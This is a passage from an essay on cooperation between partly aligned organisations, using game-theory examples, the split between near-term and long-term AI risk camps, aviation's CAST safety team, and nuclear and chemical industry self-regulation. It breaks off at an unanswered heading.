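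They might do better without a joint scheme. If B could change its project so that it no longer set back A's aim, they would return to (6, 6), which is better for both than the weak scheme. Two organisations that can't work well together may still gain a lot by asking each other which of their plans do damage.

Ord suggests another solution when joint work can serve only one side's project. Suppose A and B together could achieve 13 on either aim but nothing on the other. Working on A's project would be worth 11.7 to A but only 1.3 to B, which is less than the 6 each gets working separately, so B would refuse. A would refuse to work on B's project for the same reason. If they tossed a coin to choose the project, each could expect (11.7 + 1.3)/2 = 6.5, which is more than 6. If the opportunity came up every year, they could take turns.

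In practice, A and B would have to estimate these numbers, and might disagree about whether a scheme would achieve 8 or 5. Two organisations with identical values could fail to cooperate for that reason alone.

### Near-term and long-term AI risks

Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They saw a loose split between people who worry about near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about more advanced systems in the long term. The two camps seemed to differ over how much uncertainty to accept before acting, and over whether today's policies will still matter when the technology has changed. Stix and Maas thought both camps could support some of the same policies without settling these questions.

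They proposed four areas where this might work:

- **Publishing research that people could misuse.** One camp worries about fraud and the abuse of vulnerable people, and the other about open development of very advanced systems.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both camps had already worked together on international rules.
- **Disinformation.** Both camps need a public that can tell what is true.
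- **Hidden influence over people's behaviour.** One camp objects to surveillance and manipulation by companies. The other fears that one generation could use such tools to fix its values in place for ever.

Stix and Maas assume that a community has much more influence on policy when it presents a united front. They support this with three historical cases. A public quarrel in 2003 reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and their openness helped inform policymakers. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

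Three selected cases can't show how much unity mattered. A united front can also spread the blame for a failure, as happened after the campaign for California's SB 1047. The missile case supports the narrower lesson that allies should agree on something specific.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that the agreements they propose could be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far the two camps agree. Both might favour caution in publishing research, for example, but split over whether a company should release a model that anyone can download and modify. Some researchers fear misuse of such models, while others fear that without them a few companies will control the technology. Stix and Maas also worry that agreeing quickly on one policy could cut short a discussion that would have produced a better one. They see these agreements as a stopgap for urgent problems, and recommend tying each to a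 concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

A commentator whose field was solar geoengineering went further soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, calling for a broad political coalition in a "shared battle". On this view, both camps worry that a few companies can make dangerous decisions for everyone else, and who controls the companies' systems matters more than whether those systems are stupid or superintelligent. The commentator argued that both camps should therefore want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny, and added that smaller coalitions had held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade.

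One reader agreed that the camps shared interests but doubted that they would want the same things in practice. Both might say that evaluations are important but disagree seriously about which to run. The reader also thought that coalitions tend to dilute their members' goals, and that people reason less openly when they have allies to please. Another reader replied that each camp could run its own evaluations, and that joint pressure for more testing would increase funding and demand for both kinds. Allies can also improve each other's reasoning, because each knows things the other doesn't.

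Both readers could be right about different situations. A law that makes companies pay for more testing gives both camps more of what they want, as the (8, 8) scheme does. But if a company will give outsiders only two weeks with a model, one camp's tests may displace the other's. The call for a coalition also has a weakness that neither reader raised. Its proposed common ground is opposition to the leading developers, but some safety organisations work closely with those companies or inside them, and think a careful developer is part of the solution.

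More recent work has had narrower aims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* recommends joint work on particular problems and leaves open whether the two communities or their philosophies can or should come together. One of these problems is that safeguards can interfere with each other. For example, researchers have found that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. This resembles the case in which B's project sets back A's aim, and the first step would be to find out where it happens and whom it harms.

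Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the stances that 163 papers took on the risks and remedies they mentioned. These were the papers that discussed the other field's positions or combined both fields' concerns. The model classified 71% of the stances as endorsements, 26% as qualified support and only 1.4% as rejection. This suggests that researchers who engage with the other field find a lot to accept. But these papers are under 5% of the total, and nobody independently checked the model's classifications. The figures also don't show whether joint projects achieve more than separate ones.

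Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede that bridging the camps could sometimes dilute AI governance, and that open confrontation or separate work might then be better. They also set aside goals that may be impossible to reconcile. The dilution objection therefore still applies to a general alliance between the camps, but it is weaker against a single project that has a defined result and that either side can leave.

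The papers on competition between developers mostly agree that racing undermines safety. They disagree mainly about whether an agreement to slow down could be credible and enforceable. Some agreements are much easier to keep than others, even when the parties' goals differ by the same amount.

### Which agreements need monitoring?

Suppose the (8, 8) incident scheme works only if both A and B put in their budgets. If only one joins, its money achieves nothing, while the other's separate project goes ahead. In each cell, the first number is the value to A and the second is the value to B.

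| | B joins | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 8, 8 | 0.6, 5.4 |
| **A works alone** | 5.4, 0.6 | 6, 6 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a hare alone. A does best to do what it expects B to do, whether that is joining or staying out. With these numbers, A should join if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that B will.

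Once both have joined, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement is self-enforcing. A and B need reassurance at the start, such as a public commitment or a common launch date, but not inspectors afterwards. Rawls similarly describes a prudent treaty between rival states as one that both know neither would gain by breaking.

Such an agreement can still end if circumstances change. Suppose a new donor enables A's separate project to achieve 10 instead of 6. If A left while B stayed, A would now get 9, which is more than the 8 from the joint scheme, and B would get 1. Critics of such partnerships worry about this kind of sudden collapse, and B could protect itself by asking for a notice period.

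Other agreements are tempting to break from the start. If A and B both want the attention of the same officials, each can promote its own cause, as before, or also attack the other's. A could dismiss present harms as a distraction, and B could dismiss extinction as science fiction. An attack raises the attacker's progress on its own aim from 6 to 8 but reduces the other's progress by 4.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
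|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **A attacks** | 7.4, 2.6 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by attacking, and the same is true for B. If both attack, each gets 4, whereas a truce would give each 6. But a promise alone won't sustain a truce, since each would gain by breaking it. Stix and Maas fear an outcome like this, in which public quarrels lead policymakers to treat both camps as just another pair of interest groups.

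Ord points out that regular checks can help, because they turn a single deal into a repeated one. An organisation that breaks the truce gains 1.4 in that round. If the other organisation finds out and never trusts it again, the one that broke the truce loses 2 in every later round. The truce is then worth keeping if, after each round, there is at least a 41% chance of another. But A can only respond to attacks it knows about. It would notice a hostile newspaper article but might never hear about a private briefing.

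For a one-off deal, Ord suggests that each side deposit money with a third party and lose it if caught cheating. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the deposit has to be worth more than 14 to outweigh the gain of 1.4. Few small charities could afford to tie up ten times what they could gain by cheating.

Shared goals are a safeguard that takes less effort than monitoring. In this example, A is tempted to attack because it gives present harms so little weight that the damage hardly matters to it. If each organisation gave its own main aim less than two-thirds of the total weight, neither would gain by attacking, and both would hold back without any monitoring. A and B can run a productive incident database together with less agreement than this, but neither could safely rely on the other's restraint unless they agreed this much or could check on each other.

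## How did rivals in aviation come to work together on safety?

In the 1990s, American airlines, aircraft makers and pilots' unions shared only some of their goals. Airlines competed for passengers and bargained with pilots over pay, while manufacturers competed for the airlines' orders. But all of them wanted fewer crashes. US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people, according to Robert Matthews of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in AeroSafety World (2007). The FAA regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control.

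Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*, an account by the safety director of the airlines' trade association, describes the industry's fear that crashes would become more frequent even if the accident rate stayed the same. For ten years, accidents had destroyed about 1.4 airliners per million flights worldwide, and Boeing expected the number of large jets to nearly double by 2016. At the same accident rate, the world would then lose almost one airliner a week. Passengers might stop trusting all airlines, including those with perfect records. This is a case of shared fate, in which one member's accident damages all the others.

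Each party also had its own worries. Pilots had reason to fear that they would be punished for admitting a mistake. Airlines did not want to pay for expensive measures that achieved little. The FAA was under political pressure because a White House commission had called in February 1997 for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The agency could write new rules, but companies often fought them for years (Hart, 2018, *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*). Hart, a former chairman of the US accident investigation agency, says that David Hinson, who led the FAA in the mid-1990s, did not think more rules or tougher enforcement would bring the death rate down.

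The airlines' association, Boeing and the largest pilots' union formed a joint safety team in January 1997 and deliberately left the government out at first. They spent the year agreeing on priorities. The FAA announced a very similar list of priorities in April 1998, and the two sides merged to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Some accounts date CAST to 1997, when the industry team began, and others to 1998, when the government joined as an equal partner.

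### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose its measures

CAST has one co-chair from industry and one from government. Its members have included rival manufacturers, several unions, the space agency NASA and the Department of Defense. Membership is voluntary, but each organisation sends someone senior enough to commit it to action. Members can speak freely because the others keep what they say confidential. The work proceeds in stages:

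1. A joint team studies one type of accident. It takes well-documented cases, sets out the sequence of events in each and identifies what went wrong.
2. The team lists measures that might have prevented the accidents and scores how effective each would be.
3. A second joint team asks whether each measure is practical, considering the technology, cost, timetable, regulations and likely public reaction.
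4. CAST approves a short list, with a plan that states who will do what, when and at what estimated cost.
5. Each member carries out its part.
6. A permanent data group tracks progress and estimates how much risk the measures have removed.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) gives more weight to deadlier accidents. Its later figures use "full planeload equivalents", so an accident that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents at US airlines, which add up to 13.9 full planeloads.

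Suppose the records contain two accidents, one that killed everyone aboard (1.0) and one that killed a fifth of those aboard (0.2). A measure with a 50% chance of preventing the first and a 10% chance of preventing the second would remove 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52 of the total risk of 1.2, or about 43%. If it applied to only half of all flights, it would remove about 22%. CAST can then compare that benefit with the measure's cost.

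The first team studied crashes in which pilots had flown a working aircraft into the ground, usually at night or in cloud. These were the leading cause of airline deaths worldwide. The team examined ten such accidents from several countries and found 106 possible safety measures, which the second team turned into eight projects. One was a terrain warning system, which compares an aircraft's position with a stored map and alerts the pilots if they are heading for high ground. Manufacturers supplied the equipment, airlines installed it and trained their crews, and the FAA made it compulsory.

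CAST monitored the system after airlines adopted it. Pilots' reports showed that it sometimes gave false alarms and that some pilots were starting to take the warnings less seriously. Analysts used data from many airlines to find what set off the false alarms. CAST then agreed two further measures, and pilots reported fewer false alarms. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes this type of accident as virtually eliminated from US commercial passenger flights.

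CAST made cooperation easier by rejecting measures that cost a lot for little benefit. Matthews put the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. An airline could still have left the spending to others, but FAA inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it has not considered the risks CAST identifies. CAST's success is therefore weaker evidence that competitors would accept measures that cost them more than they gain, such as delaying a profitable product.

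### How much of the improvement was due to CAST?

Different figures suggest that CAST either narrowly missed its goal or slightly beat it. Its own data group estimated that CAST's measures had removed 73% of the earlier risk by 2007. The risk of death on US airlines fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, but this figure includes reductions from all causes. The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a summary on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, credits the whole 83% to CAST's measures.

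Neither figure shows how much of the improvement was due to CAST. The 73% depends on expert judgements about whether a measure would have prevented past accidents. In *Aviation Safety* (2000), the GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, complained that four of the five teams that had started introducing measures under the FAA's wider programme had no way to tell whether those measures worked. It also pointed out that fatal airline accidents are too rare to show the effect of any single measure.

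Flying was becoming safer anyway. A study led by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to ScienceBlog's *Airline Safety Continues to Improve, New MIT Study Shows*. That is an average fall of about 54% every ten years. The American fall of 83% was considerably faster, but the comparison is rough because the worldwide figures include the United States and countries that copied CAST, such as China, which committed to 27 of CAST's measures.

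Two facts support giving CAST substantial credit. The accident rate had barely changed in the decade before it began, and most airliners that would be flying in 2007 had already been built or designed when CAST formed, so new designs could not have lowered the rate much by then. The effect of regulation is harder to separate from that of CAST's work. The terrain warning system was both a CAST project and a legal requirement, and industry support for a measure may have made it easier for the FAA to require it.

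### Why pilots report their own mistakes

CAST gradually moved from studying crashes to looking for warning signs in ordinary flights. Often only the person who made a mistake knows about it, so aviation has developed several protections for people who report mistakes.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. The FAA, which regulates aviation, helped set it up, but NASA receives the reports because it can keep the FAA from learning who sent them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they publish anything, and FAA regulations forbid the FAA from using the reports to punish people. Hospitals later adopted the idea.

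Airlines also run their own reporting programmes. A committee from the airline's management, the union and the regulator reviews each report, and if the committee accepts it, the airline cannot use it to discipline an employee. The protection does not cover gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsehoods. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it through one of these programmes. They explained that they could see only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The airport could then fix the fault, which might otherwise have misled the next crew.

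Aircraft also record thousands of measurements on every flight. Airlines send some of this data, along with their employees' reports, to a shared programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit contractor, removes identities and combines the data, so an airline can compare itself with the industry without seeing a named competitor's records. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024.

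Every party gives something up. Pilots admit mistakes, airlines share sensitive records, and the FAA gives up some chances to punish. The arrangement also keeps information from outsiders. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, can ask ASIAS only for information related to particular airline accidents. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that the ASIAS board must approve each request and any of the information the NTSB wants to publish.

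### What cooperation missed in the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual. It was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. The FAA had delegated much of the work of checking the aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

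Boeing and the FAA both belonged to CAST, but its methods were poorly suited to finding this fault. Pooled flight data can reveal patterns across many flights but are much less useful for judging a new design before it enters service, especially if the manufacturer has a commercial reason to play down a change. To find the fault, a regulator or another outsider would have had to examine the design and ask what would happen if the sensor failed.

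The FAA also had a warning after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, according to a document that a congressional committee released in December 2019. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. CAST's measure of success includes neither crash because it covers only US airlines.

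### The warnings before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The airliner belonged to PSA Airlines, which was operating the flight for American Airlines. Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that one controller was handling both airliners and helicopters. In the last few minutes, the helicopter crew did not hear the controller say that the airliner was "circling" to a different runway, and later missed an instruction to pass behind the airliner because someone on the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch. The crew said they could see the airliner, but the NTSB thinks the instructor was probably looking at a different one.

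The route left little room for error. A helicopter flying along the riverbank at the permitted maximum of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to that runway. This helicopter was at about 278 feet, probably because its altimeter read too low. The NTSB's list of causes included the FAA's decision to put the route so close to the runway approach and its failure to act on warnings.

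There had been many warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar recorded 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these may have been safe, since the pilots could have had each other in view. But in 85 cases the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. FAA software also flagged 874 potentially risky encounters of all kinds around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none of them as a near collision, largely because they were checking for broken rules rather than danger.

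| Organisation | What it knew | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Airport controllers | Where helicopters and airliners came too close | They could propose changes to the route but not make them |
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar data, many reports and the controllers' proposals | Staff missed the pattern, and managers resisted the proposals |
| PSA Airlines | Its own pilots' reports and pooled airline data | It had no access to the radar counts |
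| US Army | Very little | It did not monitor its helicopters' flight data or take part in ASIAS |

The airlines' pooled data could even have been reassuring. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. These orders were less common around Reagan National (13.9 per 10,000 flights) than across the country (21.7). But the system does not give them to a landing aircraft below 900 feet, so they could not reveal the danger at the altitude where the collision happened.

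Part of the failure was that safety information was not shared. The Department of Defense had been a member of CAST from the start, but the Army did not take part in ASIAS, and pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed no hazard reports in the previous year. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

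However, the FAA had enough information to act. After a near miss in 2013, controllers formed a group that proposed moving or removing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. This did not happen, and members recalled getting no explanation. They also suggested marking danger spots on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved the term "hotspot" for places on the ground. Six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts.

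The NTSB recommended a public database of close encounters and a way to tell operators promptly when they have been involved in one. Both would make warnings harder to overlook, but they would do less to address another problem. The NTSB found that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though the agency had a formal system to protect them.

### The new US Aviation Safety Team

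A new US Aviation Safety Team (USAST) now brings together CAST, its equivalents for helicopters, private aircraft and drones, and ASIAS. USAST plans to set up a central decision-making structure and a national registry of safety issues. One aim is to reduce duplication, according to Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team*. The FAA is also merging the safety management work of five of its divisions into one organisation.

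A shared registry could help with dangers that involve both airliners and helicopters, such as the one in Washington. It would help more if someone had to answer each warning by a deadline and publish the reasons for rejecting a proposed remedy. Centralisation also carries a risk, because if one office wrongly dismisses a danger, other teams may assume it has dealt with the problem.

### Higgins's proposal for AI

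James Higgins, who studies aviation safety at the University of North Dakota, proposed a similar body for AI in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (October 2024). AI companies, regulators and academics would meet to look for dangers before they cause a disaster. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe output, and reports would go to both the company and the shared body. The body would also collect data from the AI systems and search it for warning signs.

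Higgins says that AI companies seem to work on safety individually, but they have already set up industry bodies. Higgins's proposal still goes further than a forum for companies, since it includes regulators and a common stream of reports. It might also collect the records of AI failures that companies have kept out of the AI Incident Database, partly for fear of lawsuits. Aviation's protections are only a partial model because they mainly limit punishment by regulators and employers, and AI companies would also want protection in court.

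Aviation had several advantages that AI lacks. CAST's members had decades of independent accident investigations to draw on, and they agreed on what counted as a failure. AI companies and their critics disagree about which harms matter most, so they would find it much harder to score safety measures on a single scale. They could start with a narrower problem, such as AI agents that access computers without permission.

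AI companies also compete differently from airlines. Higgins notes that airlines do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals, whereas Anthropic's brand strategy reportedly presents it as the "healthy alternative". A company that sells itself on safety may be reluctant to share its best methods with competitors or admit failures to them. But a serious accident at one AI company could turn the public against all of them, which gives them some of the same reason to cooperate that airlines had.

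The report button might produce many complaints about wrong answers, mostly from people with no training in spotting serious faults. Users also risk little by reporting, so they need less protection than pilots do. Employees who know about a failed test or a warning that managers ignored do need such protection. A body modelled on CAST would have to protect them from their own companies, and it would need a regulator able to act on their reports.

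## Why did nuclear operators police one another when chemical firms did not?

American nuclear operators grade one another, while airlines pool records of their mistakes without grading each other. Each nuclear operator lets engineers from other companies inspect its plants, and a chief executive whose plant does badly has to explain why to the other chief executives.

US nuclear operators began policing one another after equipment failures and mistakes by plant staff caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to set higher standards, improve training and share what it learned. By the end of the year, utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body through which the industry sets and checks its own rules. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power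 Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former chief executive of INPO, attributes its creation partly to the strong leadership of William Lee of Duke Power and to an ultimatum that made membership compulsory in practice. No law requires utilities to join, but every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged ever since.

Utilities had a reason to accept inspection by their peers because another accident could turn the public and the government against every plant, however well its owner ran it. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, takes its title from this idea. Utilities also had a great deal of money at risk. By Ellis's count, they cancelled 97 planned reactors and lost billions of dollars, though rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed.

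### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO has about 300 permanent staff and borrows many more people from its members, who expected to lend it about 650 for short visits in 2025. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.) A full review works roughly like this:

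1. INPO analyses the plant's data, and observers watch staff at busy times, such as when the plant shuts down to refuel.
2. A team of about 18 to 25 people, some of them from other companies, visits the plant. They compare its operations, maintenance, training and fire protection, among other things, with standards that INPO wrote with its members' help.
3. The team watches operating crews deal with simulated emergencies.
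4. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.
5. The team reports to the company's chief executive in person. It may pass on worries that rest partly on intuition, so that the company can act before performance falls.
6. INPO sends its report to the company and to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The results affect what the company pays for insurance.
7. INPO checks later whether the company has fixed the problems.

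INPO gives each plant either a full review or a smaller visit about every two years, and monitors the plant's data in between. The smaller visits can involve as few as four people if the plant is doing well. By January 2026, just under 70% of plants needed only the lowest level of attention, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

INPO keeps the detailed reports private, but other operators learn which plants are performing poorly. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported in August 2010 that chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with weak plants explain what went wrong and what they will do about it. A chief executive who expects questions from 20 others has a strong reason to know what is happening at the plant. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said in the same article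 that he always knew what was going on at the company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

If a company still does not act, INPO's chief executive can go to its board of directors. INPO can also suspend a member. The NRC's power to fine a company or close its plant reinforces these sanctions. INPO tells a company about anything the company has to report to the NRC. If the company does not report a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears of it. The two bodies otherwise try to keep their roles separate. The NRC enforces minimum legal requirements, while INPO's standards often go beyond them.

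### How Peach Bottom resisted

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, showed that a determined member of INPO could withstand peer pressure for three years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin, the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply accepting responsibility (Austin, 1988).

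| Date | What INPO or the NRC did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO found declining performance and told the two most senior executives | Began an improvement programme in 1985 |
| December 1985 | INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, 5 | Reacted defensively at the meeting about the results, according to Pate |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticised poor management and a "defensive attitude" | Drew up a larger improvement programme after meeting NRC officials |
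| October 1986 | INPO raised the rating to 4 | Reorganised its nuclear managers and hired outside engineers to work with each shift |
| March 1987 | The NRC ordered the plant to shut down | Asked INPO to form a panel of industry advisers |

The NRC acted because the outside engineers reported that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The engineers had first complained to the company's managers, without success. An internal investigation later collected allegations that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights, and that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. The company at first refused to let INPO see this material. Pate insisted, and INPO's representative eventually read it at the company's headquarters.

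INPO had identified poor supervision at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix the problem. It took whistleblowers and a regulator with legal power to stop the reactors. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) says INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, leading to a shutdown order in one case. But at Peach Bottom the order came first, and INPO asked the company to share the critical letter ten months later.

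INPO had more success in changing the company's leadership. The executives blamed the operators and the plant, and pointed out that their other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate thought Limerick was the exception and that the trouble came from headquarters, where nobody appeared to have lost a job over it. In September 1987 INPO again gave Peach Bottom a 5. When its team presented more criticism in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised the company had just reorganised.

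In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and concluded that the reorganisation would not be enough. He also asked the company to show INPO's private rebuke to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials, which meant that people with power over the company would read it. The insurer could reconsider the risk, the co-owners were losing money while the plant stood idle, and the board could replace the executives.

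Austin resigned within a week of forwarding the letter, and the chief executive, James Everett, retired in April, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), which describes Everett's retirement as a direct result of INPO's criticism. The shutdown must also have weakened both executives. A company spokesman later estimated that it cost $300 million, far more than the NRC's $1.25 million fine. That fine was a record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

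Pate also criticised the company for adding so many outside checks that its own managers might feel less responsible for safety, a worry similar to Sagan's about redundant guards. The operators resented the outside engineers and may have behaved worse as a result, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned what was happening.

### The cost of secrecy

INPO argues that staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to keep what they say private. This is plausible, and resembles the case for confidential reporting in aviation. But people who lived near the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had no right to know that INPO had given it the lowest rating in 1985. After months of unsuccessful requests by the state, Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release files in September 1988. The company appealed, and gave the state access to confidential material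 only under an agreement in February 1989.

Secrecy also makes it hard for independent researchers to check whether plants with bad INPO ratings improved faster than others, or whether inspectors were too lenient with companies that would later inspect the inspectors' own plants.

The industry's overall record has improved. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran at about 60% of capacity, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation have also fallen substantially. INPO can reasonably claim some credit, since it spread methods that worked and pressed weak plants to adopt them. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and companies gained experience with their reactors. Nearly every operator joined INPO at the same time, so there is no similar group of non-members for comparison.

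Operators also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive. A reactor that runs without faults is usually safer and sells more electricity. Like CAST in aviation, INPO is therefore weak evidence that rivals would give up profits for safety.

### The international version, and what Fukushima exposed

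Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. WANO also sends teams of peers to inspect plants and share lessons. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers plants in countries including the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania and South Africa. WANO has also had centres in Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, belonged to WANO. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its backup power supply. Three reactors melted down. Tokyo Electric's engineers had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami of roughly that height was possible, but the company had not strengthened the plant's defences.

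Membership of WANO, the nuclear operators' peer-review body, did not prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011. Before then, WANO's reviews concentrated on how staff ran a plant and gave less attention to whether its design could survive an extreme event. After the accident, WANO extended its reviews to emergency planning and some basic features of plant design. Japan's regulators were also at fault, because they had the legal power to demand better protection and had not used it.

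The accident also showed that one nuclear operator's failure can harm operators in other countries. It set back hopes for new American reactors and led Germany to speed up the closure of its own. American and German operators therefore had good reason to care about the height of a seawall in Japan, but almost no power to get it raised.

International cooperation has become harder in some ways. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several utilities have moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre. American export controls have also reduced what INPO can share abroad. But operators are still adding to the system. A new centre is under development in Shanghai, and all plants that work with the Atlanta centre now report the same kinds of data.

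### Why INPO is hard to copy

Ellis doubts that other industries could easily reproduce INPO. American utilities had one accident that frightened all of them. Most served separate regions, so they competed less than ordinary companies. They used essentially the same reactor technology and had few commercial secrets to protect from one another. They also chose leaders for INPO from outside the industry and limited its work to safety. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because that could make its judgements less credible.

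The nuclear industry may now be losing some of these advantages. Camacho (2026) reported in April, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that several start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to do so within the year. Three others left the possibility open, and an adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small commercial reactors.

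Reactor start-ups are developing different designs and competing for investors, so they have more to lose by sharing information than established operators do. INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with some of them so that talks can take place. Many have also never run a reactor, and haven't seen whether INPO's help would save them money. Their hesitation is understandable, because INPO built its standards around large conventional plants. But an accident at a start-up's reactor could damage every established operator, including those that have followed INPO's advice for decades.

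INPO cannot force them to join. Insurers could make membership worthwhile, and companies that apply for conventional NRC licences will have to meet federal training rules, which existing operators satisfy through INPO's accreditation. However, the NRC planned in 2026 to reduce inspections at power plants, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture strong. That argument is much weaker for companies outside INPO. Fewer inspections could also weaken INPO's influence over its members, if they come to think the regulator is less likely to step in when they ignore INPO.

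### Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for those who lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The environmental policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes when the public thinks an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself.

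The main American chemical industry association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than a hundred recommended practices between them. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' health and relations with neighbours, but they did not specify how much a company had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by replacing a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

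Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association did not send inspectors. It could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law often limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

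A programme like this can attract poor performers that want to share a good reputation they have not earned, a danger that *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses as adverse selection. It can also suffer from moral hazard, in which a member does less than it promised because nobody can tell. If outsiders treat membership as a sign of good conduct, a polluting company may face less pressure after it joins.

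### Did members pollute less?

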